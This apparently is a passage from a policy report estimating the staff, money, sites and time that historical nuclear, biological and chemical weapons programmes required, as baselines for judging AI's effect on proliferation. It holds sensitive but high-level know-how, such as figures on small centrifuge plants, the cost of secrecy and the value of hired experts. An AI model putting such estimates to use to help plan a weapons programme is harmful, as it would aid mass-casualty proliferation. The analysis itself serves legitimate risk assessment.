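South Africa's weapons site accounted for a larger share of programme costs than Los Alamos did in the Manhattan Project. ISIS puts the site's annual budget at about 10 million rand in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million at the end. Nine years at those rates would total 90 to 225 million rand, or 13 to 33 per cent of Stumpf's total, compared with 4 per cent for Los Alamos. This estimate is rough because the rand lost value over the decade, and the true share was lower if Stumpf's total leaves out the plant. But a country that wants only a few weapons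 can build a small plant, and it may not be able to shrink its design team in proportion. Help with design could then save a small programme a larger fraction of its costs than it would have saved the Manhattan Project.

Finishing the design a year earlier would not necessarily have saved South Africa any time. The country completed a full-scale device without nuclear material in 1977 and another in 1978, but its enrichment plant did not supply enough material for one until late 1979. An accident then stopped the plant, and it delivered no more weapons material until July 1981. Stumpf writes that the later weapons followed at less than one a year, in step with the plant's output.

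ISIS gives a different reason for the slow pace after 1981. Armscor's engineers did not accept the 1979 device as a finished weapon, because it could not be delivered and did not meet the safety and reliability rules they were drawing up. They spent several years refining and retesting their own version. The first to pass came in August 1987, and three more followed before the programme ended. On this account, the delay came from checking and testing as well as from a shortage of material, and AI might speed up checking and testing more easily than the production of material. South Africa's first weapon dates from 1979 if "weapon" means a device that could explode, or from 1987 if it means one that the armed forces could rely on.

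The starting date is just as uncertain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that former president F. W. de Klerk and the IAEA dated the decision to build weapons to 1974, while Stumpf held that the aim remained peaceful until 1977. Armscor told ISIS that the change came in 1978. The time from decision to first device was about five years by de Klerk's date and under two by Armscor's. It was more than eight years from the start of work on the enrichment plant. This last figure is the most useful for comparing programmes, because the work on the plant took time whatever the government meant to do with its product.

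### Iraq

Iraq's programme has the widest range of estimates. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) valued the equipment and personnel that Iraq used between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. They estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. UN inspectors had only begun to uncover the programme the year before, and Kay had led some of the inspections.

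The two ends of the cost range seem to be successive guesses rather than calculated limits. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the first estimate was about $5 billion and later ones doubled it. The meaning of the figure has also changed as sources have repeated it. Davis and Kay applied it to the whole programme, including weapon design, but NTI gives the same $5 billion to $10 billion as what Iraq spent exploring ways to enrich uranium. If NTI's description were correct, the whole programme would have cost more.

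Iraq's staff figures are also ambiguous. The Federation of American Scientists profile *Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3)* estimates that the weapons project and the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission had a combined staff of about 7,000 in 1991. The commission had employed only about 2,000 people before the weapons project began. So 7,000 is either the number of scientists, who worked alongside another 20,000 workers, or the total staff of the two main organisations.

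Jafar Dhia Jafar, the programme's scientific head, gave a total much closer to the lower figure. Fox News' *Book*, a report on the launch of his memoir, quotes him as saying that about 8,000 people were involved "directly or indirectly" by the end of 1990. Davis and Kay may have included builders and factory workers whom Jafar left out, although "indirectly" ought to cover some of them. A cautious analyst would use 7,000 to 8,000 for the core organisations and 27,000 as an upper estimate for everyone whose work contributed, but would not treat either figure as a count of scarce experts.

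Iraq itself supplied much technical detail. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, lists destroyed facilities at seven sites. The FAS profile names thirteen projects and groups, several of which shared a location or supplied a larger plant. The directorate also says that Iraqi staff wrote a declaration of more than 1,600 pages more than five years after the events, mostly from memory because inspectors had taken the original reports. When the IAEA asked for a chapter summarising what the programme had achieved, Iraq refused, saying any such assessment would be speculative.

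Others estimated how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Davis and Kay thought one enrichment factory had brought it within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for one. Jafar said his team was "three years away, give or take a year". The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* judged that the long-range programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. These estimates agree fairly well, but each assumes that the remaining work would have gone more or less to plan.

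The Washington Times (2003) reported that Imad Khadduri, who had worked in Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, found "blatant exaggeration" in a 1990 progress report to Saddam Hussein when he was copying the programme's secret files a year later. Khadduri also attacked the credibility of Khidhir Hamza, a defector who had testified before the US Congress. He said in The Irish Times' *Iraq has no N-weapons, claims expatriate scientist* that Hamza had avoided any responsibility that would have made him a bomb-maker. Both men had worked in the programme, so that experience alone doesn't show whose account is reliable.

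### The three programmes compared

| | United States | South Africa | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 1942 to August 1945, or from 1940 with early research | 1971, 1974, 1977 or 1978 to 1989 | 1981 to 1991 |
| Time to first device | Under 3 years from late 1942 | Under 2 to more than 8 years, depending on the start date | Never reached |
| Peak staff | 125,310 | About 300 at the weapons site; enrichment staff unknown | 7,000 to 27,000 |
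| Total ever employed | About 485,000 by August 1945 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cost | $1.89 billion to end of 1945, in dollars of the time | Under 680 million rand, or about $200 million in 1995; coverage unclear | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| Main sites | 3, among several hundred | 4, including an unused test site | 7 |
| Outcome | 4 devices by August 1945 | 6 weapons, later dismantled | None completed |
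| Type of source | Official accounts and personnel records; total employed is a historian's estimate | Officials' statements and interviews; inspectors checked the material | Inspectors' estimates, the programme head's recollection, Iraqi declarations |

Brookings puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. That is roughly a hundred times Stumpf's figure for South Africa, although converting old rands properly or adding the missing cost of the plant could change the ratio a good deal. The choice of baseline can therefore matter more than the effect of AI. If an AI system had cut the cost of the Manhattan Project by 90 per cent, the project would still have cost about ten times Stumpf's total for South Africa.

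Headcounts exaggerate the spread further. The American peak is more than 400 times South Africa's 300, but it counts the entire programme, while the 300 worked at a single weapons site. Los Alamos is a better match for that site, and it had at most about seven times as many people. Most of the remaining difference must lie in the workforce that produced the fissile material, for which the South African figure is missing.

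Part of the gap reflects how many weapons each government wanted. The United States spent 73 per cent of its money on plant, building a system that could keep producing bombs rather than just a handful. Brookings puts the average cost of the four devices ready by August 1945 at $5 billion each in 1996 prices, but that average would have fallen with every further bomb the plants produced. South Africa set a limit of seven weapons and, according to ISIS, could make only one or two a year at its peak. Iraq, like the United States, wanted an arsenal rather than a single bomb.

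The Americans also paid for speed. A government that can wait needs fewer people at any one time, but the United States built plants for uranium and plutonium at once and used more than one method for the uranium. It also spent $27 million on heavy-water plants as a precaution and made little use of the product during the war. South Africa studied both materials in the 1960s but gave up its plutonium reactor project in 1969, partly because the project was taking resources from enrichment. It then waited years for a single small plant to produce enriched uranium.

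Outside help is harder to separate. The Manhattan Project had no earlier programme to copy. South Africa sent staff to Europe and the United States for training in the 1950s and 1960s, received a research reactor from the Americans, and later imported equipment in violation of sanctions. Stumpf's total probably doesn't include the earlier training, and it can't include what other countries had spent to gain the knowledge South Africa received. ISIS nevertheless judged that South Africa depended less on imports than Iraq or Pakistan did.

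These three countries include no mid-sized programme, such as Britain's or France's, and no completed programme that relied as heavily on technology acquired abroad as Pakistan's did. Iraq never produced a weapon, so it is impossible to tell how much labour its purchases would have saved. The difference between the American and South African totals is not an estimate of what outside help is worth, because the two countries also differed in how large an arsenal they wanted and how long they were prepared to wait.

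## What biological and chemical weapons programmes took in people, money and plant

The Soviet Union ran the world's largest biological weapons programme, and published estimates of its workforce range from about 30,000 to over 60,000 people. Biological programmes left inspectors much less to measure than nuclear programmes, which left fissile material. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned the weapons, so governments that kept developing them had good reason to hide their staff and spending. The output of chemical programmes is better documented than that of biological programmes, but their costs are not.

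### Counting the Soviet workforce

Soviet work on biological weapons began in 1928, but the large headcounts all describe the programme after about 1972. The leadership decided at that time to rebuild it around genetic engineering (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes four main parts of the rebuilt programme: Biopreparat (a new and nominally civilian organisation) and the facilities under the Ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

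Biopreparat's civilian status was a cover. Its first head was a general, and officers on loan from the Ministry of Defence managed it, according to Russian press reports summarised in Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996). The ministry also kept its own institutes. In 1987 the Soviet government declared five laboratories that the ministry controlled, but did not admit what they were for.

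Estimates near 30,000 for the Soviet biological weapons programme's workforce cover only Biopreparat, while estimates of 60,000 or more also include the ministries. The Russian press put Biopreparat's workforce at 25,000 in 1992. Kenneth Alibek, its first deputy director until he left for the United States in 1992, told Congress he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities (Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*). He said that over 60,000 people were involved in the programme "to varying degrees" in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that Biopreparat accounted for more than half of them.

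*Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by Jonathan Tucker in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the fullest breakdown: about 40,000 people at Biopreparat, 15,000 at the Ministry of Defence's institutes, 10,000 working for the Ministry of Agriculture and smaller numbers elsewhere, for a total of about 70,000. Tucker also credits the total to Alibek, whose two sets of figures, published in the same year, differ by 8,000 for Biopreparat, which he helped to run. Alibek may have been describing different dates, or Tucker's figure may include Biopreparat staff who did not report to Alibek.

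Other sources mostly repeat the high totals rather than confirming them. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives 60,000 staff in about 50 institutes and attributes this to Biopreparat's former deputy chief, who is Alibek again. An FAS page gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in a network of military and civilian laboratories, plus another 10,000 or so in Defence Ministry laboratories. The two ends of the first range match the press figure and Alibek's figure for Biopreparat alone, so the range may be two counts of Biopreparat mislabelled as covering the wider network.

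Some official figures are far lower. In 1993 Russia declared twelve facilities with at least 6,000 staff, and in late 1994 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 6,500 to 25,000 workers at 20 facilities. A Russian general claimed in September 1992 that only 400 scientists worked on the research. Leitenberg thought 400 was too low even for 1992, when the programme was shrinking. He took the wide American range as a sign that little was known about what each facility was doing.

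### How many of them were scientists

Estimates of the number of scientists differ even more. The press reports said 1,000 of Biopreparat's 25,000 workers were scientists, while Tucker gives 9,000 scientists and engineers among 40,000. Including engineers may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. An official at a Moscow centre that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research gave GAO an estimate for the whole programme of up to 5,000 senior scientists and 10,000 other people with relevant skills.

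Leitenberg lists 400 people at Biopreparat's Leningrad laboratory, 1,200 at Obolensk, near Moscow, and over 3,000 at Koltsovo in Siberia. These were among Biopreparat's most important research centres, but they employed less than a fifth of its 25,000 workers. Senior scientists reportedly made up only about a tenth of Koltsovo's staff. If that proportion held throughout Biopreparat, it had about 2,500 senior scientists.

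As the money ran out, Obolensk lost 54 per cent of its staff between 1990 and 1996 but only 28 per cent of its scientists with doctorates, according to Tucker. Managers at six institutes told GAO that they had let administrative and technical staff go to keep senior scientists. Their choices suggest that they expected senior scientists to be the hardest to replace, although a laboratory trying to survive on research grants does not need the same staff as one developing weapons. A few thousand people is a better starting point than 60,000 for estimating how much scarce expertise the Soviet programme used.

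### Where the cost and the military headcount come from

The most useful figure for a budget comes from *Nuclear Blindness* by Christopher Davis (1999), who is not the Davis of Davis and Kay. He wrote that Biopreparat probably cost at least 1.5 billion roubles to create and run in its first 15 years, and that the Ministry of Defence's own facilities probably employed another 15,000 people. He cites no source for either number.

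The total of 1.5 billion roubles appears to be an annual budget multiplied by fifteen years. In 1996 Leitenberg put Biopreparat's budget in the 1980s at 100 million roubles a year, which gives exactly that total. This is an inference, since neither author makes the connection. If it is right, the total applies a 1980s rate to years in the 1970s when Biopreparat was still being built up, and it adds no evidence beyond the annual figure. Leitenberg's account of Biopreparat relies heavily on Russian newspapers, and he cites no budget document.

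Davis's figure of 15,000 military staff matches the one in Tucker's breakdown, published a few months earlier. Davis also gives at least 50,000 people for the system around Biopreparat, which is the sum of Tucker's figures for Biopreparat and the Ministry of Agriculture. The most likely explanation is that Tucker and Davis both used Alibek's numbers, or got them from people who had spoken to him.

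If so, the military figure is less reliable than the civilian one. Alibek was responsible for Biopreparat's staff but not the ministry's. Zilinskas writes that even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, and that its scientists learned what they knew of military plans from military colleagues. A decade earlier, Zilinskas had written that the Ministry of Defence's part of the programme was the larger one and was unknown to outsiders. That is hard to reconcile with Alibek's statement that Biopreparat had more than half the staff. Either the ministry employed far more than 15,000 people, or by "larger" Zilinskas meant something other than headcount.

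The budget doesn't fit the headcount well either. Divided among 25,000 employees, 100 million roubles comes to 4,000 roubles each. The average Soviet wage in the mid-1980s was about 190 roubles a month, or 2,300 a year, so wages alone would have taken more than half of the budget. With 40,000 employees, they would have taken about nine-tenths, leaving little for new laboratories, equipment and supplies.

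Other budgets probably paid for much of the plant. In 1989 the Ministry of Defence built an $18 million animal-testing centre, which GAO staff later toured, at a non-military institute near Moscow. Leitenberg found that money for the programme passed through several ministries, including civilian ones. The 1.5 billion roubles are therefore best read as a minimum for one part of the programme.

### Sites, cover work and idle factories

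Even an accurate headcount would overstate the labour that went into Soviet biological weapons, because many employees spent part or all of their time on other work. Christopher Davis says that civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any Biopreparat site. According to the FAS page, the staff were split about evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes. Leitenberg found no information on the proportion. Applied to Alibek's figure of 32,000 employees, Davis's estimate gives about 27,000 people doing weapons work, and the FAS split gives about 16,000.

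Some of this disagreement comes from defensive research, which Davis might count as part of a weapons programme and FAS evidently does not. According to Zilinskas, offensive and defensive work went on side by side, often in the same institutes. A headcount for such an institute includes both. One military institute developed a vaccine that the country gave to millions of farm animals. A weapons programme needs some defensive research to protect its own workers and troops, but it does not need to protect the nation's livestock.

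Factories held in reserve are hard to measure by counting staff. The Soviet Union planned to begin large-scale production only when war with the United States seemed likely, and Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight plants kept for this purpose. At several of them, the special equipment stood idle in closed workshops while the rest of the plant made ordinary products. The payroll of such a plant includes people who had nothing to do with weapons and leaves out any extra workers it would have needed in wartime. A staff count also captures little of the cost of the plant itself.

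Counts of sites have similar faults, and they count a garage the same as an institute with 3,000 staff. Christopher Davis says Biopreparat had 52 sites, but adds that some were workshops, garages or cover operations. Tucker counts 47 non-military facilities and five military ones, which also makes 52, so Davis may have wrongly attributed the military sites to Biopreparat. US intelligence had identified nine facilities, then raised its count to 16 known or suspected ones and soon afterwards to 20.

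Duplication added to Biopreparat's staff, much as it raised the cost of Iraq's nuclear programme. Biopreparat sometimes gave the same project to several facilities to see which would come up with the best idea, according to Christopher Davis.

Few participants could have said how large the programme was. Secrecy rules limited what each group knew, and Zilinskas reports that the programme was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons. The scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed did know that they worked on weapons, because the security service had briefed them on a supposed American programme that they had to match. A production worker in a civilian plant with a closed workshop did not need to know that. Alibek's phrase "to varying degrees" covers both kinds of participant.

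### How far to trust the Soviet sources

Official records would settle much of this, but few are available. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history, as saying they learned far more from interviews than from declassified records. They rate Western intelligence on the programme as meagre and often of dubious value for the 1970s, and only a little better for the 1980s. The Soviet leadership papers that Leitenberg has used show that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, knew about the programme, and that discussions from November 1986 included proposals to destroy the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme, but Leitenberg takes no staff totals from these papers.

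The remaining sources are the defectors, chiefly Alibek. In the United States he had a financial interest in how seriously people took the threat. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* that, by his own count, he had won about $28 million in federal grants or contracts for himself or his employers. This is a reason to seek confirmation of his larger totals, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. His figure of 32,000 for the staff under him deserves the most weight, because knowing it was part of his job. Russian officials, who gave figures in the hundreds, had a motive to play down the threat.

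Leitenberg found no evidence for Christopher Davis's early claim that long-range missiles with biological warheads were available for launch before 1985. Leitenberg concluded that the delivery systems the Soviet military had produced could not reach the United States apart from Alaska. Davis also called the programme "extremely cost-effective" as a strategic weapon because it had cost little compared with nuclear research. That judgement depends on the doubtful figure of 1.5 billion roubles and on the weapons having worked at strategic range.

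### The American, Iraqi and South African programmes

The American biological programme ran from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in November 1969. It employed roughly 4,000 people at its wartime peak and cost about $60 million during the war, both around 3 per cent of the Manhattan Project's figures. It did its research at Camp Detrick (later Fort Detrick) in Maryland, and in later years it also had a production plant in Arkansas and a test ground in Utah. By 1969 the armed forces had accepted seven agents for use in weapons. Leitenberg judged that Soviet research and development was at least ten times as large as the American effort of the late 1960s. That would put the American staff at that time somewhere between 2,500 and 6,000, depending on which Soviet total he meant.

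Iraq's programme was much smaller. It took about sixteen years to deploy biological weapons, counting from 1974, the start date Iraq gave, or six counting from its second attempt in 1984. *Biowarfare Lessons, Emerging Biosecurity Issues, and Ways to Monitor Dual-Use Biotechnology Trends* (Purkitt, 2005) describes an early phase in which about nine scientists from several ministries began secret research. That work had produced no significant results by the late 1970s, and the government divided the staff among other agencies. In 1984 a new group of biologists started work inside the country's main chemical weapons complex, and in 1987 they moved to a separate laboratory. Iraq began building them a dedicated factory in 1988 and had deployed biological weapons by the end of 1990.

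During those six years, Iraq's biological programme had help that would not appear in its budget. For three of those years, the biologists worked inside a chemical complex with its own buildings, guards and administration. According to Christopher Davis, Iraq also finished the factory quickly by taking equipment from nominally civilian facilities. Some of the leading scientists had trained in Britain and elsewhere in the West. Iraq said the programme produced 25 missile warheads and a larger number of bombs. UN inspectors found evidence to support part of this account, but Davis wrote in 1999 that the programme's true scale was still unknown.

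South Africa's Project Coast, which ran from the early 1980s to the early 1990s, combined chemical and biological work. The figures usually quoted, about 200 staff and $10 million a year, cover both together. The army's medical service ran the project under a military doctor, Wouter Basson, and placed the research in front companies. Purkitt notes that many of the scientists were veterinarians. She also reports allegations that Basson and other managers made large personal profits when the companies were privatised. If they did, the budget overstates what the project spent on research.

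Project Coast's biological side is known mainly for poisons meant for killing individuals, which South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated in 1998. Unlike supplying an army, making a small quantity of poison for an assassin requires no large plant, stockpile or tests of bombs or missiles. Citing Project Coast to show that a state can get biological weapons with 200 people can therefore mislead if the kind of weapon isn't specified. Iraq is a better example of a small programme that produced arms for military use, but the size of its workforce is less certain.

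### Chemical programmes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and let inspectors check them. The United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in 2023. Russia declared almost 40,000 tonnes. These totals are much more certain than anything known about Soviet biological stocks. They also show that even a well-placed insider may remember such figures loosely, since a senior Soviet strategist quoted by Zilinskas put the country's chemical arsenals only "on the order of 1,000s of tons".

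The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service had nearly 70,000 people in uniform at its peak in 1943, more than half as many as the Manhattan Project employed a year later. Most of them did not make chemical weapons. The service also supplied gas masks, smoke, flamethrowers and incendiary bombs, and it sent units overseas, although the United States never used its gas in that war. Using its headcount as the labour requirement for a chemical arsenal would therefore be a worse mistake than using Biopreparat's for a biological one.

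Iraq's programme had a narrower purpose. Iraq produced agent mainly at the Al-Muthanna complex, and told UN inspectors that it had made about 3,850 tonnes in the 1980s. It used most of this in the war with Iran. The inspectors oversaw the destruction of the rest, so the output is fairly well established, but there is no equally firm total for staff or spending. The early failure that Purkitt describes was as much chemical as biological, because Iraq ran the two efforts together in the 1970s.

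The Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 estimate is still the best general guide to cost. It put a chemical arsenal of several hundred tons at tens of millions of dollars, more than a biological arsenal but less than a minimal nuclear programme. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, and Islamic State made chemical weapons, but neither built a stock anywhere near that size.

### The cases side by side

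| Programme | Staff | Cost | Duration | Main sites | Output | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological, after 1972 | About 30,000 at Biopreparat; over 60,000 with the ministries | At least 1.5 billion roubles for Biopreparat's first 15 years | About 1972 to 1992 | 40 to 50, plus a test island | Military arsenal and reserve plants | Weak: defectors, interviews and press reports |
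| US biological | Roughly 4,000 at the wartime peak | About $60 million during the war | 1943 to 1969 | 3 | Military arsenal | Good: official records |
| Iraqi biological | About 9 scientists at first; no firm total | No firm total | From 1974 or 1984 to 1991 | 3, used in turn | Small military arsenal | Fair: Iraqi statements, partly checked by inspectors |
| South African, chemical and biological | About 200 | About $10 million a year | Early 1980s to early 1990s | Several front companies | Biological side: mainly small-scale poisons | Fair on purpose, weaker on money: testimony and investigations |
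| US chemical | Nearly 70,000 in the Chemical Warfare Service in 1943, mostly on other work | No total for gas alone | 1917 to 1990 | Several arsenals | Military arsenal; nearly 28,000 tonnes declared | Good on stocks, poor on labour |
| Iraqi chemical | No firm total | No firm total | About 1981 to 1991 | 1 main complex | Military arsenal; about 3,850 tonnes, mostly used | Good on output, poor on labour and cost |

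The Soviet programme is the largest in the table, but its total is the least well documented. The American biological programme has much better records and also produced a military arsenal, so it is a sounder baseline. However, its best staff figure comes from the war, and most of its weapons came later.

### One dollar per square kilometre

People who argue that biological weapons are cheap often quote a 1969 comparison of what it costs to cause civilian casualties over one square kilometre: about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. *CBW: The Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Livingstone and Douglass, 1984) helped to spread these figures. People who repeat them usually credit a group of experts who appeared before a United Nations panel, but seldom name the experts or explain how they calculated the costs. A statement made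 to the panel is also not a finding of the UN's own 1969 report.

The comparison assumes a large-scale attack on unprotected civilians with weapons that work. It gives a cost per square kilometre, as if the programme already existed and the attacker paid only for each additional square kilometre. The one-dollar figure leaves out the laboratories, factories, tests, failed projects and years of salaries that came before the first weapon.

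Adding those costs back greatly narrows the gap between biological and nuclear weapons. Suppose one state spends $60 million on a biological programme, as the United States did during the war, and then $1 for each square kilometre attacked. Another spends $1.89 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project, and then $800 for each square kilometre. If each attack covers 1,000 square kilometres, the average cost is about $60,000 per square kilometre for the biological programme and $1.9 million for the nuclear one. The biological programme is still cheaper, but by a factor of about 30 rather than 800. Even that factor overstates its advantage, because the United States had not built a usable biological stockpile by 1945.

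The figure of $1 per square kilometre leaves out research staff, and for judging AI that omission matters more than the ratio. If an AI system halved the research staff a biological programme needed, it could save thousands of person-years without changing the figure.

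## Turning historical totals into comparable figures

Unlike the one-dollar figure, a raw historical total often includes too much, because it covers things that a proliferator starting today would not have to pay for. The Manhattan Project's $1.89 billion paid for several routes to the bomb at once, wartime haste, and discoveries that anyone can now read about. To use it as a baseline, an analyst has to correct for all of these and for changes in prices since 1945. The first correction is for output, because totals for different arsenals can't be compared without it.

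### One weapon or an arsenal

In 1967, UN consultants estimated the cost of two ten-year warhead programmes. Producing one warhead a year would cost $104 million in total, or over $10 million per warhead, while producing ten a year would cost $188 million, or $1.9 million per warhead. Design and manufacture came to $18 million in both cases. Dividing a large programme's budget by its number of weapons therefore greatly understates the cost of the first weapon.

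Including aircraft and missiles makes a bigger difference to the total. The consultants put a modest force of bombers, missiles and warheads at $1.7 billion or more over ten years, and estimated that Britain and France would each have spent about $8.4 billion on their nuclear forces by 1969. The cost of "a nuclear programme" could be anywhere from $104 million to $8.4 billion at the prices of the time, an 80-fold range.

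The Office of Technology Assessment's estimates also refer to different outputs. Its $200 million estimate was for a nuclear route producing one bomb a year, and its $10 million estimate was for a biological plant producing a large arsenal, so the figures don't show how much cheaper one weapon is than the other.

### From headcounts to person-years

The Manhattan Project's headcounts can be roughly converted into person-years using Wellerstein's replacement rate of 17 per cent a month. The project had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945. If the first 125,000, equal to the peak workforce, filled new posts, the other 360,000 replaced people who had left. With 17 per cent of the workforce replaced each month, 360,000 replacements correspond to about 2.1 million person-months of work, or roughly 180,000 person-years.

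This figure is crude because turnover was not constant. But multiplying the peak workforce by the project's length of about two and three-quarter years would give 345,000 person-years, nearly twice as many. That would be too high, because the workforce was far below its peak for most of that time.

Man-hours are easier to convert. The UN consultants estimated that assembling fifty bombers would take one to two million man-hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 500 to 1,000 person-years, plus at least another 1,000 for design and development. For fifty missiles, they gave a peak workforce of 19,000, including over 5,000 scientists and engineers. Converting that figure to person-years requires knowing how quickly the workforce grew and shrank.

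### Parallel routes and haste

The Manhattan Project built three uranium enrichment plants as well as its plutonium works. According to Brookings, the enrichment plants cost $512 million, $478 million and $16 million. Without these plants and the heavy-water plants it built as a precaution, a project that relied on plutonium alone would have cost about $860 million. Leaving out the Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities, which mostly served the uranium plants, reduces the total to about $700 million, or 37 per cent of what the project spent.

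However, subtracting the cost of every unused route gives too low a figure, because it assumes that the programme chose correctly the first time. In 1942 nobody knew which route would work, so the extra plants were insurance against failure. A government today knows that a bomb can be made from either uranium or plutonium, so it needs less insurance, but it still doesn't know whether its own engineers will manage the route it has chosen. The single-route figure is therefore best treated as a lower limit.

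The cost of haste is harder to remove because the accounts don't separate it from other spending. Haste also reduced what the money bought. After the first test, Oppenheimer suggested that the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb could make several bombs instead of one. Wellerstein told a reader of his article on costs that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because the change would take time.

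*Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes the industrial project behind a first, small batch of weapons. A proliferator can finish sooner by choosing faster but more expensive technologies, or by putting more resources into the tasks that hold up the rest. The same weapon therefore has many possible costs, and a budget is hard to interpret without the project's duration. Comparing the cost of a three-year American project with that of a fifteen-year project elsewhere mixes the price of the weapon with the price of getting it early.

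### Secrecy

The Office of Technology Assessment's $200 million estimate was for a programme carried out openly and without international controls. A larger, clandestine programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much ($2 billion to $10 billion) and might still fail or be discovered.

The multiplier reflects the clandestine programme's larger size as well as its secrecy. If the larger programme would have cost five times as much in the open, to use an invented figure, secrecy itself multiplied the cost by between 2 and 10. The Office did not separate the two effects. It used Iraq, which spent 10 to 20 times the minimum, as its example, so Iraq's spending can't independently confirm the range.

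Some of the cost of secrecy falls on budgets outside the weapons programme. During the war the FBI carried out so many background checks for the military that it turned a sports arena in Washington into a filing centre. A proliferator's police and intelligence services would probably bear similar costs. It is best to list secrecy as a separate item and assume the same degree of it with and without AI. Otherwise, someone comparing an open programme that used AI with a secret one that didn't could attribute a large saving to AI when most of it came from not having to hide.

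### Help from other countries

A national budget leaves out what a country learned from research that another country paid for. Britain worked with the United States on the bomb during the Second World War, and some French scientists worked on it too. The later British and French budgets therefore don't cover all the research that the two countries' weapons depended on.

Hired experts distort the totals more. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that key people from a programme like the Soviet one could speed up a new programme significantly, chiefly by helping it avoid designs that would not work. One adviser adds one person to the headcount and perhaps 0.01 per cent to the budget, but may save years. Bought material distorts the totals even further. The Office thought that buying fissile material on the black market might be many times cheaper than making it, though it found no reliable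 evidence of militarily significant smuggling from the former Soviet Union.

An analyst can account for foreign help either by adding what the state would have had to spend without it, or by assuming that the present-day proliferator gets the same help with or without AI. The second is usually easier because it doesn't require pricing the help.

### Two answers to what the Manhattan Project would cost now

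The usual conversion uses consumer prices. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index 1913* lists the official American index for every year since 1913, with 1983 prices set at about 100. The index rose from about 18 in 1945 to about 322 in 2025, nearly 18-fold, so $1.89 billion becomes about $34 billion in 2025 dollars. The National Park Service gives a similar figure of over $30 billion in 2023 dollars.

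The alternative is to keep the project's share of national output constant. American output was about $228 billion in 1945, so the project's $1.89 billion was 0.83 per cent of that year's total. In the third quarter of 2025, output was about $31 trillion a year, and 0.83 per cent of that is about $260 billion.

The second answer is nearly eight times the first because real output in the United States has grown as well as prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 current-dollar output grew at an annual rate of 8.3 per cent, while its measure of consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 2.8 per cent. A figure converted by share of output rises at the first rate and one converted by prices rises at the second, so the gap widens whenever output grows faster than prices.

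| Conversion of $1.89 billion | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, 1945 to 2025 | $34 billion | How much would buy the same quantity of ordinary goods today? |
| Share of national output, 1945 to 2025 | $260 billion | How much would be an equal burden on today's American economy? |

Neither shows what the same plants would cost to build now. Wellerstein tried to get closer to that figure by using an index of production workers' pay, reasoning that most of the work was construction. He arrived at $30.1 billion in 2012 dollars, while adjusting for consumer prices would give about $24 billion. The Brookings figure of $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars is also well above the roughly $17 billion that consumer prices would give. An analyst who compares one programme's total from Wellerstein with another's from an ordinary inflation calculator will introduce a difference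 of a quarter through the choice of index alone.

The 0.83 per cent output share is also easy to misread, because it compares the $1.89 billion spent over four calendar years with one year's output. In 1944, the most expensive year, the project spent $939 million, or about 0.4 per cent of that year's output. By the UN consultants' figures, France spent a larger share, about 0.7 per cent a year, on its nuclear forces between 1960 and 1964, although that included aircraft.

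Adjusting for consumer prices is better than scaling by share of economic output for judging what a proliferator needs. Scaling by output would imply that a bomb becomes harder to build as America grows richer. Wellerstein calculated that the project's peak workforce was about 0.2 per cent of the American labour force, and the same share today would be nearly 400,000 people, but a larger labour force doesn't mean that a bomb takes three times as many workers. Shares help show whether a government can afford a programme, if they are calculated from that government's own economy. A programme costing $100 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the output of a $100 billion economy, and about 0.0003 per cent of America's.

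### What changed before AI

The largest correction is for later knowledge and equipment, and uranium enrichment is the clearest example. Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that better access to information and better design and manufacturing tools should eventually put nuclear weapons within the technical reach of even developing countries, and that there was evidence this had already happened. His main example was the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium whose basic design engineers developed in the 1960s.

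*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a passage from Kemp's article on how far staffing needs fell. One wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

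Comparing 12,000 people with about fifty exaggerates the improvement, because the Oak Ridge plant was built to supply far more than one bomb a year. The 12,000 also includes people who ran the plant, while the fifty includes only people who built one. Still, scale alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference, and all of it came before modern AI.

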